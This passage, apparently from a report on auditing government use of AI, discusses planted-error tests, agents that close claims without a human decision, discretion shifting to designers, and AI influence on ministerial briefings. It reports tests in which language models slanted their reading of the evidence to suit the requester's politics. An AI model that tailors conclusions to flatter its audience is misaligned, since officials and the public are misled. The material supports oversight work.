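The time testing takes is a more serious objection for small offices than for large ones. At ten minutes per claim, officials would spend about 33 hours on 200 test claims, compared with 50,000 hours on 300,000 real recommendations. The auditor would also need time to prepare. A town with 500 claims a year could not spare 200 of them, and a test with 20 would give a very rough figure. It would be reasonable to require the counts from every office, and the tests only where software handles many decisions or errors do serious harm.

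Secrecy is easier to deal with, because the measure consists mostly of totals, which would hardly help a fraudster. Knowing when and in which direction a model's threshold changed might help one, so the office could publish the month of each new version and give the details only to the auditor. For some police systems even the totals might be sensitive, so the auditor could publish the share without the counts behind it.

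### Agents and many small steps

The formula works only if someone can identify a decision. This is harder with software agents, which carry out a task in a series of steps. An agent might look up a claimant's income, ask her for a bank statement, remind her once, and close the claim when she doesn't reply. No official has refused the claim, and none of the steps looks like a refusal.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes three positions for the human. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. All three date from a time when a program produced an output and a person received it. An agent may take dozens of actions before anyone sees a result, and each action can limit what the person can still change.

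An auditor could count outcomes instead of steps, including every event that changes a claimant's position: a payment, a refusal, a suspension, a debt, or a claim closed without a decision. For a sample, the auditor would trace the agent's log backwards to check whether anyone had seen the case while a different outcome was still possible. If nobody had, the weight would be 1. If someone had, the auditor could plant errors to test whether that person would have noticed a mistake.

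This would count the closed claim, which a list of formal decisions would miss. It would not show which of the agent's steps mattered most, and it would work only if the logs were complete enough to follow.

### Discretion that moves to designers

A high delegation share could mean that power has moved to different people, rather than to fewer. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how Dutch agencies went from having officials judge each case to having programs decide all of them. They argue that discretion passed to the system designers, legal specialists and IT experts who turned the law into code.

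The main example is student grants. Officials once knew many of the applicants and had great freedom in deciding their grants. One might grant a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department might refuse a student who arrived by car. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. By the early 1980s, officials could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. After a detailed new law in 1986, the computer decided without officials, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected.

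A count of automated decisions would show the whole change happening in 1986. The delegation share, weighted using planted errors, would probably have been close to 1 several years earlier, and the new law would hardly have changed it.

But the share would not show who had gained the power. Bovens and Zouridis point out that designers had to define vague terms and decide how to link one agency's data to another's. In one program, designers interpreted the rules on students' travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. For traffic fines, by contrast, the law set a fixed amount for each offence, so the designers of a program that issued millions of fines had little to interpret.

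The objection is therefore right that the share measures how far officials have stopped deciding individual cases. Even with a share of 1, parliament, the civil servants who write the code or a supplier could still have close control. Each dated version should list the choices that affect results, such as the definition of a household or the threshold for an investigation, and who made each one. An auditor could then tell these cases apart by counting how many choices came from the law, the office and the supplier.

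This works best for software that follows written rules. When a model learns its criteria from past cases, its designers choose the data and the objective but may not know which criteria the model applies. In that case, caseworkers have lost some discretion that no designer has gained.

### Measuring influence on policy

The share of political decisions delegated to AI has no obvious denominator. A ministry may decide one million benefit claims a year but change the rules for them only once. Whoever selects the evidence, drafts the briefing and narrows the options also influences a decision before it is made.

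*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares this with the government of imperial China. Under the Ming dynasty, secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document that reached the emperor. He could reject any reply, but there were too many documents for him to work out his own answers, so the secretaries' drafts effectively became the decisions. Niu argues that AI systems which retrieve, rank and draft could gain the same influence while ministers still sign everything.

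There is some evidence that ministers and officials use AI, although registers reveal little of this use. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch reports in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper he often used a chatbot for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When the group requested his prompts under freedom of information law, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. In Britain, New Scientist obtained seven of Peter Kyle's prompts from when he was technology secretary, but the government rejected later, broader requests as vexatious.

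Surveys of staff may reveal AI use that official counts miss. The Roosevelt Institute contrasts a 2023 survey, in which mayors reported that only 2% of cities were using AI, with a 2024 survey in which more than half of senior government workers said they regularly used it. The surveys were a year apart and covered different people, so the gap between them does not measure hidden use. Asking managers and their staff the same questions in a single survey could measure it.

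Knowing how many officials use a chatbot would still not show what the chatbot changes. Marsh and his colleague Michele Loi tested language models with prompts like those officials might write. In one test, a policy analyst asked for an evidence-based view on regulating AI. The model's reading of the evidence favoured strong regulation when the request came from a centre-left politician's office and caution when it came from a centre-right politician's office, with "medium" confidence both times. In another test, a model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 when it was attributed to a university institute and 0.58 when it was attributed to an energy foundation that opposes nuclear power.

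The tests were small, and Marsh stresses that the pattern was not universal, but they suggest a way to audit real briefings. An auditor could rerun the original prompts for a sample of briefings with a different minister's name or a different source, and count how often the conclusion changed. This would require offices to keep the prompts and record which version of the model they used.

| Work before the decision | What the office would keep | What an auditor could test |
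|---|---|---|
| Ranking evidence | Which documents the system included, excluded or cut short, and why | Whether it regularly leaves out one kind of evidence |
| Drafting a briefing | Prompts, the first draft and the final text | Whether the conclusion depends on whom the briefing is for |
| Shaping a rule | The options proposed, and who added or removed each one | Whether a team working without AI proposes different options |

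The first row follows Niu's proposal to attach an "evidence bundle" to each important output. This file lists what the system used and what it left out. Niu suggests the same for welfare cases. The office could keep the bundle confidential and let an auditor look for patterns across hundreds of briefings.

The third row is the closest equivalent to a planted error. For a few important policies each year, a second team could prepare the options without AI. If both teams proposed much the same options, the software probably had little influence on the choice. If ministers chose an option that only the AI-assisted team had proposed, the software might have influenced the choice, though two teams working without AI would also propose different options. The comparison would be expensive and could cover only a few cases, so it would work better as an occasional study than as a field in a register.

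Counting public scandals could be misleading, though it would take much less work. Niu examined ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024 and found that governments with more sophisticated online services were less likely to have an AI failure listed in a public incident database. The sample is small and the main estimate is imprecise. Niu also accepts that the data cannot show whether these governments have fewer failures or just less visible ones.

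Some of AI's influence would appear only in a comparison between offices. If officials in five departments ask the same chatbot similar questions, their advice may agree because the chatbot gave them similar answers, and a minister could mistake that agreement for five independent opinions. An auditor with access to all five sets of prompts and drafts could check where the agreement came from.
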